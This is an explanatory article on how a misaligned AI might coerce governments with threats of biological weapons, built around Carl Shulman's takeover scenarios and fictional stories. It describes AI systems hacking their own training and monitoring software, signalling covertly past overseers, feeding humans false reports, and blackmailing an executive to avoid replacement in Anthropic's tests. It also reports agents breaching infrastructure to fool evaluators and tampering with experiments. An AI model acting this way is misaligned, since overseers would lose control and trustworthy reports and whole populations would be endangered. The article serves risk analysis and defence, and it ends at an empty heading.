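# Misaligned AI coercing humanity with threats of mass-casualty weapons

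## How Carl Shulman thinks misaligned AI could take over

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with those its developers intended. If such systems became capable enough, they might attempt an AI takeover, in which they overthrow human governments or take control from them by force, threat or deception. In June 2023 the researcher Carl Shulman described one way this could begin before the AI systems had an army of their own. They would acquire a biological weapon capable of mass casualties, meaning it could kill a large share of a population. They would then use the threat of it to deter governments from shutting them down and to win concessions.

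An AI could use a threat of mass-casualty weapons for deterrence, which means stopping people from doing something, such as cutting the power to a data centre, or for compellence, which means making them do something, such as handing over a factory. Shulman compared the AI's position to mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. Either kind of threat must be credible, meaning the target must believe both that refusing will bring the punishment and that obeying will prevent it. The target may doubt the second because of a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because nothing can hold one side to its promise later.

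Shulman was then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that this was only Shulman's second podcast and that many earlier guests had traced their biggest ideas to him. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a June 2024 interview from 80,000 Hours, likewise credited him with great influence on how leaders in the field picture the world they are creating. Most of his takeover scenarios are in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the second half of his 2023 conversation with Patel.

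Shulman wanted to describe concrete mechanisms, which he thought the public debate lacked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and an earlier guest of Patel's, had argued that a far more capable mind would have better plans than any a human can describe. Patel compared this to chess, where you can be sure that a strong program will beat you without knowing which moves it will play. Shulman granted some of this, since nobody can name in advance the software flaw that an AI would exploit. But chess players know that strong players build up a better position and later convert it into captures, and people know a fair amount about how hacking, biology and power politics work. He reasoned that if an outcome is likely, it shouldn't be very hard to sketch roughly how it could happen. He also relied little on speculative technology. Molecular nanotechnology would make a takeover much easier if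 it worked, but he put little weight on it because many people doubt that it would.

### Where the AI systems come from and what they want

Most of the scenarios that worried Shulman involve an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do most AI research and so improve faster and faster. His argument for expecting one starts with the history of computer chips. Over the period he cited, the computing power a dollar buys rose about a millionfold, or roughly twenty doublings, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold, or a little over four. Each doubling of effort therefore produced between four and five doublings of computing power per dollar. Once AI does the research, doubling the computing power also roughly doubles the number of researchers, and most of that gain goes toward making the next doubling come faster. Shulman thought the ratio had fallen somewhat by 2023 and acknowledged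 that other inputs could become bottlenecks.

To explain why such systems would want power, Shulman relied on an argument by Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy. Training favours behaviour that humans rate highly, but different motives can produce that behaviour. One system might care about the reward itself, while another might have some goal out in the world and behave well to keep training from altering it. Both act just as an honest system would while humans control the rewards and the computers, but both have a reason to stop if they get a chance to take that control. Shulman borrowed a comparison with King Lear, whose daughters flatter him until he has given his kingdom away.

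Human error adds to the problem. If graders mark down a true answer because it offends them or because they have the statistics wrong, training pushes the system towards being honest only where a lie would get caught.

### Losing the software controls

Shulman's scenario involves many AI systems acting together. Safety schemes that rely on one AI to police the others fail if every AI would welcome a takeover and all can act at the same time. He didn't think coordination would be much of an obstacle. Encrypted messages are hard to stop, and AI systems could leave each other signals in web pages or scientific papers that no human would notice.

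In Shulman's account, the decisive failure happens well before robots start shooting people. Training would have penalised such violence, so by then training must already have stopped working. Everything humans use to steer an AI is software: the programs that adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the tools for inspecting those weights, and any lie detector researchers might one day build. An AI that can hack the servers it runs on can tamper with all of these. During an intelligence explosion, AI systems would also be designing their successors or the software those successors will run on, so they could plant weaknesses in advance.

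Humans might not notice. Shulman described a "Potemkin village" of happy reports, in which alignment seems solved and AI seems to be on its way to ending disease. The AI systems also needn't escape to other computers. There are a limited number of giant server farms, all easy to identify, and systems that stay where they are can keep using the chips, electricity and labour that humans supply.

Something like this first step has since happened on a small scale. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 AI agents under test at the company broke into its research infrastructure and gained administrator access to a research cluster. The agents also targeted the automated systems that evaluate models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). OpenAI took about a week to learn that its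 agents had also breached another company, Hugging Face. Investigators told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool a test's automated scorer. The incident is therefore good evidence that AI systems can reach the systems meant to check them before anyone reacts, but weak evidence about whether they want to take over.

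### From intelligence to hard power

Hard power is the physical ability to enforce one's will, for example through control of weapons, territory or the power supply to a data centre. AI systems that had taken control of the servers they run on would have a great deal of intelligence but very little hard power, and humans could still destroy the buildings that house those servers.

Shulman expected the AI's earliest moves to require a lot of knowledge but little equipment. He applied the same reasoning to the intelligence explosion, in which a better program speeds up every existing chip while a better chip design helps only with chips not yet made. One such early move is theft by hacking. North Korea already raises revenue this way, with capabilities he called puny beside those of the United States or China. Stolen money wouldn't pay for a national army, but it could pay people, including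 criminals, to carry out physical tasks under false pretences. Biological weapons are another example, since they depend more on scientific skill and less on mines and large plants than nuclear weapons do.

From here his account divides according to when the AI systems show their hand.

### The delayed path

Misaligned AI systems could wait while humans who trusted them went on building chip factories, computers and robots. Shulman thought that with AI supplying the labour, the stock of robots and industry might double in a matter of months. The AI systems would end up running most of it.

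Patel wondered why anyone would agree to a robot army, and Shulman pointed to rivalry between states. He said a major power that skipped such an industrial expansion would be helpless against one that had gone through it. A country with a lead of a year or two could delay the dangerous step, but as rivals caught up, its leaders might decide to take the risk. Even without a formal army, AI would be operating the factories. Patel also objected that nobody would be naive enough to give one AI access to every robot. Shulman replied that by then subverted AI systems would have designed the robots' software, including its safeguards, and could have made it "vulnerable from the bottom up".

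The takeover itself might then consist of a largely automated military disobeying an order from its government. The AI systems would not need a biological threat, because threats are useful against opponents who can still do harm, and humans would have no force left that could reach the server farms. Humans would also have unknowingly built self-sufficient infrastructure, meaning the machines and supplies AI would need to keep running and rebuild industry without people.

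### The early path

Waiting is also risky for the AI systems. Developers may replace them with newer models, or humans may uncover the plot during the buildup. AI systems may also compete over when the takeover happens, with some preferring to act before a later generation does.

Replacement is a weaker reason than fear of discovery because it applies to fewer systems. It matters only to a system whose successors will not share its goals, and Shulman thought that systems with goals able to survive training would probably care little about the survival of any single copy.

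AI systems that move early are exposed because large models need a lot of hardware, which is hard to hide. Shulman gave the example of a model whose weights take up 80 terabytes, at a time when a leading chip had as little as 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Holding one copy would take about a thousand such chips. Smaller models can keep many of a large one's abilities, and better software would help, but he still considered the earliest phase the most vulnerable. He therefore expected a takeover to begin in secret if it could.

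The AI would use the weapon threat to protect itself during this exposed period. If people found out that their AI systems had turned against them, the obvious response would be to destroy the server farms. An AI that could kill most of the population in retaliation would be, in Shulman's phrase, "playing at the level of the superpowers", and governments might hesitate. It could then demand that they leave it alone while it built robot infrastructure, and also make offers to rival states. Shulman was clear that the threat would not be enough for a complete takeover, and that its purpose would be to hold off countermeasures until the AI had another kind of hard power.

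Making the threat, though, ends the secrecy that had protected the AI systems until then. An AI that could safely stay hidden would have little reason to make it, so the threat looks more like a fallback for systems that humans have already caught or soon will.

### How likely he thought it was

When Patel asked for the odds of a forcible takeover, Shulman said "one in four or one in five", depending on the day. His estimate covered the overthrow of the world's governments, but not futures in which people freely choose to share their society with AI. He might have said 10 per cent in the 2000s, when he hoped there would be 40 or 50 years to prepare. By 2023 he no longer expected that much time.

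Patel was surprised that the figure wasn't higher, given how concretely Shulman could describe how humanity could lose. Shulman replied partly that weaker systems come first. They are worse at judging when they can misbehave without being caught or stopped, so researchers can construct situations that tempt them to lie or seize control, see which ones do, and train against it. If bad motives appear only late in development, researchers may by then have trustworthy AI to help look for them.

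Shulman also saw a second chance, which he called a "saving throw", if the early systems turned out misaligned. While humans control the servers, training pushes an AI to produce work that humans can check and rate highly, including good plans for suppressing an AI revolt. Researchers could use this work to solve the remaining problems before the AI systems broke free. He pointed out that no human conspiracy has had to keep giving the authorities the reports they would rate highest. But he also noted that computer security is poor, that there would be many AI systems to supervise, and that an intelligence explosion could squeeze the critical work into a very short time.

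Shulman's later remarks do little to narrow his 2023 estimate. He told 80,000 Hours in July 2024 that he thought it "more likely than not" that things would turn out quite well, with humanity avoiding a disaster that kills it off and probably avoiding permanent global totalitarianism. That fits his estimate but would also fit a much more pessimistic one. More recently, Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, as Patel reported in *Paul Christiano* (2026). Christiano's forecast is only about AI's ability to take over, and a takeover would also require a motive and the failure of every safeguard.

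Shulman gave no probability for the weapon threat, and one can't be derived from his overall figure, which covers every path to a forcible takeover. His reasons for hope all concern the time before humans lose the software controls, and he was much more pessimistic about what comes afterwards. He told Patel that guerrilla resistance would fail against an AI that held territory and could watch people through billions of phones, and that a takeover would have to be prevented much earlier.

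## What the AI threatens, what it demands and what it offers

In his conversation with Patel, Shulman moved quickly between several threats that a misaligned AI could make. These threats come with different demands, and some threats look much easier to resist than others.

### Four threats

The simplest threat is a deterrent, meant to stop governments from destroying the AI's servers. Governments can comply by doing nothing, and they needn't admit that they have given in. But the AI has to prove that its weapon works, which is hard to do without using it. Patel suggested that the AI might first release something harmless but unmistakable, such as an agent that turned everybody blue.

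The AI might also demand that nobody interfere while it builds robots and factories that can keep it running without people. This is still deterrence in form, but the AI grows stronger every month, so a government that gives in now will face a worse choice later. If the AI needs land, workers or machinery that it doesn't already have, somebody must hand them over, and the threat becomes compellence.

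In Shulman's most brutal version, the AI starts by releasing an agent that kills after a delay. It has already developed the countermeasures, and it shares them only with those who surrender. This is compellence, since people will die unless they act. Because the agent is already released, nobody has to wonder whether the AI would carry out the attack. The AI also doesn't need to win over a whole government, because individuals can surrender too, and Shulman expected many to do so as they watched others die. But the AI can no longer protect its servers by threatening this attack, and a state whose people are already dying has much less reason to spare the servers.

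Finally, an AI could threaten leaders personally. Shulman thought an AI with enough access to phones and computers could know where a leader was at any time, and could use stolen money to hire people to kill them. After one convincing demonstration, other leaders might believe that they would "die today unless they go along with us". This is compellence if the leader has to give an order or sign an agreement, and it requires no mass-casualty weapon. It works by setting the leader's interests against the country's. However, it gets the AI only what that one person can deliver. Officials may refuse an order they think the leader gave under threat, and if the leader dies or resigns, the AI must threaten the successor too.

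### Bargaining like a superpower

Shulman argued that governments would have to deal with an AI able to kill most of the population the way they deal with a superpower. Governments can arrest a criminal or fire an employee, but they have to negotiate with a state that could destroy them.

The AI is comparable to a nuclear superpower in destructive power but in little else. A superpower also has territory, an army and factories, while the AI's servers depend on land and electricity that others control. The AI would still need others to build things for it, which helps explain why Shulman didn't think the threat would be enough for a complete takeover.

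The AI might be harder to deter than a nuclear state in one respect. Shulman thought its goals could survive the loss of most of its servers, as long as some copies and the means to rebuild industry remained. Early on, the AI would probably lack those means.

### Offers to rival states

In Shulman's account, the AI makes offers as well as threats. An AI that controls its own servers can copy itself elsewhere and sell its services, and he thought the technology it embodies might be worth "as much as the planet". The most likely customers are countries that have fallen behind, and he mentioned North Korea, China and Russia. The AI would ask such a country for workers and facilities to build robots or server farms under the AI's control, and in return it would provide technology to help the country catch up.

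The two sides would have little reason to trust each other, but the AI could begin by offering something whose value the government could check at once. The government would also know that if it refused, another government might accept. The AI could also promise to treat humanity well afterwards. Shulman thought it might mean this, since keeping people alive would take few of its resources, but people would find it hard to tell whether the promise was sincere.

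Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army, and found it easier to imagine the AI posing as a human group, such as a Japanese crime syndicate that wanted a server farm and couldn't rent one. Shulman agreed that one might hope governments would refuse, but he expected the AI to have plenty of arguments. It could point out that it had never elected the officials it was supposed to obey, or say that it only wanted high rewards and had nothing against people. It could argue at least as well as the best human politicians, using stolen secrets about the person it was talking to, while still threatening to use the weapon. He didn't think it could persuade every person to do whatever it wanted, because people resist persuasion, and he counted propaganda as one tool among many.

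The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, contains a fuller version of the sales pitch. The American government shuts down a misaligned model called Agent-4, but copies have already escaped. Agent-4 publishes its weights online so that any government with enough computing power can run it, then contacts leaders in several dozen countries. It concedes that they are right not to trust it completely, but tells them that the United States is building a superintelligence that would reduce them to client states, and that Agent-4 can help them keep up. It expects more interest from these countries than from the United States and China, which have strong models of their own.

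This answers Patel better than a complaint about unelected officials does. A government might deal with an AI it distrusts if it distrusts the leading power more. The scenario makes that motive easy to understand, but the governments' behavior in it is invented, so it can't show that real governments would act on that motive.

Shulman cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire as a precedent. He attributed the comparison to an OpenAI employee, probably Daniel Kokotajlo, who had written about the conquistadors in 2020. Small bands of Spaniards could win local battles with better weapons, but the empire's full strength would have overwhelmed them. They succeeded because peoples who resented Aztec rule joined them. Most of the fighters who brought down the empire were local, and the Spaniards later subjugated their allies too. Patel added the example of the East India Company, which sided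 with some Indian kingdoms against others until it controlled the subcontinent.

An AI might need fewer allies than the Spaniards did, because it could make each of them much stronger. Shulman recalled that in the initial fighting in Iraq, American forces, whose weapons were far better aimed, inflicted something like a hundred casualties for each one they suffered. AI could improve an ally's aim in the same way. It might also locate the submarines and mobile missile launchers that rivals rely on for nuclear retaliation. The ally could soon become too dangerous to attack, and the AI could keep building on its territory.

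Kokotajlo warned that he was no historian and that one set of cases "doesn't prove anything about AI". Disease also helped the Spaniards in the Americas, and the Aztecs' enemies had no comparable example to learn from, whereas governments today know how that alliance ended. Still, the conquest shows that people will join a dangerous outsider against a rival they already hate, which is the part of Shulman's argument that Patel found hardest to believe.

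### Threatening first or striking first

In most of Shulman's versions the AI makes its threat before it kills anyone. Two well-known stories published in 2025 go differently.

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, Josh Clymer imagines an AI called U3 that secretly develops biological weapons. It first uses forged intelligence to start a war between the United States and China, so that they use up their missiles on each other, and then it attacks. When a fifth of humanity is dead, U3 offers heads of state vaccines and resistant crops in return for surrender. Russia checks that the samples are genuine and accepts. The United States and China ignore the offer, launch nuclear missiles at Russian cities and bomb whatever U3 bases they can find.

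U3 attacks without warning because rival AI systems are becoming more capable every day and because intact armies might destroy its bases before it could establish itself. It bargains afterwards because it still needs people. In the story, humans outnumber robots by a million to one in 2026, and robots don't outnumber human workers until 2031. The attack on Russia complicates Shulman's point about rivals accepting first. A state that takes the AI's offer may gain an advantage, but it may also become a target for every state that refused.

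In the "race" ending of AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, the AI kills almost everyone without first making any demands. In late 2027 it considers an open coup but decides that humans could probably still "pull the plug". It works through ordinary politics instead, and might blackmail a stubborn official only when it is extremely sure it won't get caught. The American and Chinese AI systems bargain with each other, not with humans, and a jointly designed successor replaces them. By 2030 this successor runs a vast robot economy, has captured the world's political institutions and has no rival. It then uses biological weapons against people because they are in the way of its expansion.

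Bargaining is pointless in that ending because humans can no longer hurt the AI or give it anything it needs. In Clymer's scenario, humans still have missiles and useful labour, but they don't know who is attacking them until it is too late. Shulman's version is the only one where humans know about the AI while they can still destroy its servers, and the only one where a threat helps the AI much.

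The stories are weak evidence of what a misaligned AI would threaten, demand or offer. Clymer called his guesses "probably wildly off", and AI 2027 likens writing its later chapters to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The stories also aren't fully independent, since Clymer credits conversations with Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027.

### How current models use leverage

No AI is known to have threatened a government with a weapon, but researchers have tested whether models use leverage over people when they have it.

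In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported on a simulation with 16 models from several companies. Each model played Alex, an email agent instructed to serve American interests. Alex learned from its company's emails that an executive was about to replace it with a model that had opposite goals, and that he was having an affair. The researchers ruled out other ways to stop the replacement. Colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, the board was out of reach, and any successor would agree with him.

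Anthropic ran the test 100 times per model. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent, GPT-4o in 15 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick in none. The rates fell to 86 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 66 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 when the researchers gave Alex no goal of its own and said that the replacement had the same priorities. No model blackmailed anyone when there was no threat of replacement and no conflict of goals.

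The blackmail is deterrence on a very small scale, in which the model keeps the executive's secret if its replacement is cancelled. Anthropic, however, designed the test to produce this behaviour. Its researchers kept rewriting the prompts until two Claude models misbehaved more often, and they left the models a choice between harm and failure. They also placed the important facts close together, which may have prompted the models to use them. But suspicion of a test seems to have reduced the blackmail. When asked to consider first whether the situation was real, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was in a test. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use.

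Newer models do better on this test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a small rerun of the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario, in which none of the 48 responses involved blackmail. The scenarios had been public for a year by then, and the paper calls for harder and less familiar ones.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the earlier blackmail mostly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. When Claude was given an email account to run, it seems to have read the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems often do in science fiction. Training on scenarios similar to the blackmail test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in very different situations that model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training Claude to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas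 carried over better to new situations. A model can therefore pass the blackmail test and still misuse leverage elsewhere.

Other kinds of misconduct have persisted. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with an AI experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 simulated runs, while ten other models never did so secretly in 200 runs. The paper also describes a real attempt at coercion. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

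In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then privately chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. When a model took a nuclear-level action, including threats and alerts, its opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing.

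Payne concluded that the models treated nuclear weapons as tools of compellence more than deterrence. Believing a threat didn't reliably make them cautious. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible but still reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost every one it played against another model. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won 75 per cent. An AI facing shutdown would also have a deadline. However, Payne used different scenarios for the two kinds of game, so he couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

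Both experiments differ greatly from coercing a real state. Anthropic gave its models a secret and a single victim, and Payne gave his a country and a nuclear arsenal. None of the models had to acquire a weapon or convince a sceptical government that it worked. Payne's models were also threatening other models, so we can't infer from his 25 per cent figure how often human leaders would back down.

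## Could an AI build such a weapon and survive using it?

The threat Shulman described depends on the AI being able to build the weapon, which would take scientific knowledge, a way to get physical work done and enough secrecy to finish. The weapon would then have to get past people's defences, and the AI would have to survive the damage. Failure at any of these points would weaken the threat, and failure at some would end it.

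### What AI systems know

Shulman expected an AI to choose biological over nuclear weapons because making biological weapons depends more on skill than on heavy industrial equipment. He told Patel that the Soviet Union's illicit biological weapons programme employed about 50,000 people but didn't develop very much, and he blamed the technology of the time. He thought that after an intelligence explosion, AI would be far better at biology than AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and would match the best human scientists.

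The Soviet case also supports a less alarming reading. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of people on the effort and achieved little, perhaps because the work is very hard as well as because the tools were poor.

AI systems outscored human specialists on some tests of knowledge in 2025. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, described one to Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in January 2026. The task was to work out why virology experiments had gone wrong. Expert virologists scored 22 per cent on questions in their own speciality, while the best model of early 2025 scored about 45 per cent.

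Developers now rate their models as more dangerous than they did then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in that family "High" for biological and chemical risk. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. But it also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The second judgement matters more here because Shulman's scenario requires a weapon that could kill most people in the world, and nobody is known to have made one. Models may be getting closer to replacing those experts. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Anthropic says that the earlier Fable 5 can already beat experts on some biology tasks.

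AI has also designed working viruses. In September 2025 scientists used a specialised biology model to write genomes for new viruses that infect bacteria, then built them in a laboratory. Moulange told Wiblin that many worked and some outperformed the best natural ones. He took this as a sign that engineers can go beyond what nature has produced. However, these viruses don't infect people, and the scientists had to make and test them to learn which designs worked.

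### Getting the laboratory work done

An AI that can produce a thousand designs in an hour still has to wait for living things to grow. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 50 experts from universities, industry and government. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) records that some of them cautioned that the need for hands-on skill, variable experiments and limited data still hold biology back. Shulman would answer that AlphaFold made great progress without continual feedback from experiments. A lot therefore depends on how far prediction can replace testing, and it didn't replace testing in the work on new viruses.

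The largest trial of whether AI helps people with practical laboratory work found little benefit. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet, and had them spend eight weeks on common laboratory tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One of the researchers, writing for the evaluator METR (2026), said the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. AI did seem to help with individual steps, and participants may have used it badly, since 40 per cent never showed it a picture of what they were working on.

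*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' conversations and notebooks from the same trial, and makes its result less reassuring. The models had often given wrong advice, so some failures that looked like poor lab technique had started with a bad plan. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The trial is therefore good evidence about novices using mid-2025 models, but much weaker evidence about newer ones.

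People with training seem to gain more than novices. Moulange told Wiblin that in Anthropic's own studies, biologists with PhDs got little help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, meaningful help from Claude 4 Opus and even more from Claude 4.5 Opus. He thought the field had spent too long testing novices, partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful.

All of these studies measure how much AI helps a human who is in charge of the work. Shulman's AI would be in charge itself, directing hired people or automated laboratories. That could be easier, because it could hire trained staff and wouldn't have to wait for a novice to ask the right question. But it could also be harder, because workers hired under false pretences may get suspicious or quit, whereas the volunteers in the trial knew what they were trying to do and wanted to succeed.

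The closest thing to a test of an AI in charge is a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and operate the instruments. But Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built the laboratory, prepared its materials, restocked it and fixed some of its breakdowns. The demonstrations involved no living cells or animals. Earlier in 2026, Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported that much bioengineering was still too complex to automate fully. So AI systems can now run some laboratory work, but only with people there to help.

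### Keeping the work secret

Moulange told Wiblin that even a superintelligence could not make a weapon without a laboratory, sophisticated equipment and people able to use it, and he dismisses takeover stories in which being clever is enough. Each of these requirements gives someone a chance to notice. Suppliers can check what a customer is ordering, and staff can ask what their work is for.

Staff don't always find out, though. Moulange said that many people in the Soviet programme sincerely believed they were working on vaccines. An AI might deceive scientists in the same way, but the Soviet managers had a state to protect them from inspectors and awkward questions. An AI would need similar protection from a front company, a friendly government or a trusted position inside a real business, for example. A trusted position may be the easiest to get, because AI companies are keen to sell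 to drug makers. Moulange worried about models gaining unsupervised access to drug makers' laboratories, though he considered the problem solvable.

If the AI has already beaten the software controls, as Shulman assumed, the problem is harder to solve because the people supervising it would be reading false reports. They would need checks that don't run through the AI, including in-person inspections. Outside the laboratory, the experts at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable thought monitoring lagged behind the technology. BioWatch, an American system meant to detect biological attacks on cities, has often raised false alarms over natural microbes, which made officials trust it less.

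### Mass deaths and extinction

RAND, an American research organisation, studied in 2025 whether AI could wipe out humanity. Its researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explained the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but considered pathogens a plausible extinction threat.

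The team also thought that killing everyone this way would be immensely difficult. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Lethality close to 100 per cent was probably achievable, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too. The team expected the AI to fail unless it wanted extinction, controlled the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept going after society collapsed.

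This doesn't refute Shulman, because a weapon can work as a threat even if it would kill far fewer people. One that killed one person in ten would kill more than 800 million people, though that is well short of extinction. RAND's researchers didn't think that all the world's nuclear warheads could wipe out humanity, yet governments have let nuclear threats shape their decisions for decades. An AI making threats also wouldn't need to hunt down remote survivors, because the governments it wants to influence are responsible for large populations in cities.

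RAND's list still matters for coercion, because even to make a threat, the AI would have to control physical systems and get people to help it in secret.

### Defences

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that a biological attack would be much less reliable than that scenario assumes. He objected that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though cancer is supposed to have been cured by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he reasoned, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

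Buterin made a rough calculation for airborne diseases. Cleaner indoor air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid tests that let infected people isolate by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these cut transmission by a factor of 18. An outbreak shrinks once each case causes fewer than one new case on average. Measles is one of the most contagious diseases known, and each case is often said to cause between 12 and 18 others in a population with no immunity, so an 18-fold cut would be about enough to stop it. The individual figures are guesses, and Buterin gave a range of 10 to 20 for the total, the low end of which would not stop measles.

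Buterin thought a high chance of even partial failure would discourage a powerful AI from attacking, though he didn't claim that people would come through an attack unharmed. He set three conditions: the AI must not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, be able to hack everyone's defences at once, or dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to prepare.

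Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepted that a rival, friendly AI could build defences against any particular form of attack, but doubted that such an AI would exist. He expected power to be concentrated in very few companies by then, and feared that friendly AI systems even six months behind would lose. If all the most capable systems were misaligned, people would be relying on them to design the defences. They could make a show of funding many protective projects while neglecting the few that would stop them.

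Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thought this neglect might expose the AI. A company could ask human experts for their 50 best ideas for defence and compare them with the AI's list. If the AI kept missing good ideas, the company would have some evidence of a problem and could train against it. Kokotajlo replied that experts always disagree about priorities, so a few suspicious employees would struggle to convince the rest. But he conceded that this would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI. Davidson also noted that physical infrastructure takes years to build, which makes a six-month lag look less serious.

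Shulman's scenario is a hard case for Buterin because it assumes that all the leading AI systems would join a takeover, leaving no friendly second-best AI to install the filters. But filters and lamps don't need a clever AI to work, and any that people installed before the crisis would already be in place. This favours simple defences built early over sophisticated ones that AI would have to design later.

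Better defences weaken the threat even when they can't stop an attack. Suppose a weapon would kill 80 per cent of a country's people with no defences and 10 per cent with good ones. With good defences, the government would still be taking a terrible gamble by destroying the server farms, but it would no longer be risking the end of the country. The AI would also be less sure that its weapon would work. As Wiblin put it to Moulange, each extra layer of protection makes going rogue less promising, at least if AI improves gradually enough that it never gets far ahead of everyone. The effect is weaker on an AI that expects humans to shut it down anyway, because it may prefer a poor chance to none. Buterin had in mind an AI that already held a powerful position and could lose it.

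### Outliving the attack

Shulman thought mutual destruction would deter an AI less than a state because an AI could lose most of its copies and recover. It would need a "seed" of surviving copies and self-sufficient infrastructure. He pictured remote sites with flexible machines, something like future 3D printers. These might be less efficient than today's specialised factories, but they could rebuild industry as long as they made parts faster than the old ones wore out. He told Patel that AI systems with a few such seeds could use weapons of mass destruction without restraint on everything outside them.

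*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, raises a similar worry. It argues that once a rogue AI can copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy, sanctions and even military force may no longer work against it.

An AI on the early path wouldn't have that independence yet. Shulman himself called the seed "a very extreme technological demand". Chip factories alone rely on enormous supply chains, so a seed built with current technology would have to be very large. A compact one would need technology the AI had yet to develop. Rivalry between AI systems might also restore some deterrence. Shulman compared them to lions with neighbouring territories, where two lions that fight each other both lose ground to those that stay out.

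Patel asked whether the AI's reliance on global supply chains would make it easy to disrupt. Shulman agreed that supply chains and easily identified server farms were weaknesses for AI systems that revealed themselves early, but much less so on the delayed path. He thought the supply chains were mainly useful because governments could use them to regulate AI before any of this began.

An AI that killed most people too soon would therefore lose the workers who run power stations, repair cooling systems and make replacement chips. Its servers might run for a while but would eventually fail. It could try to avoid this by sparing some people, as in Shulman's version, where those who surrender receive the countermeasures. Those survivors could keep a few sites going, but they would have to do so as the economy around them collapsed.

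One proposal is to deliberately keep AI dependent on people. Governments could delay handing critical infrastructure to AI, keep control of the chip supply and favour data centres that can't run without human staff. An AI that killed its operators would then cause its own shutdown. Unlike nuclear deterrence, this wouldn't require anyone to decide to retaliate, possibly within minutes and on bad information.

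The arrangement would be hard to maintain. A country that kept people in these jobs might fall behind one that automated them. The AI would also need to automate only enough of the economy to survive and expand. And the arrangement would deter only the largest attacks, because an AI that killed a tenth of a country's population would still have plenty of people to run its servers.

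## Would governments give in?

A working weapon would gain the AI nothing if governments defied it. Patel thought they would, because the AI would obviously be aiming at a takeover, and a government would rather see most of its population die than lose all power to it. Shulman answered that leaders would expect certain death now if they refused, whereas giving in would let them go on living and perhaps catch up with the AI, or accept its promises, which might even be true.

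Patel assumed that giving in would lead to a takeover, and Shulman assumed that refusing would lead to an attack, but neither outcome is certain.

### A worked example

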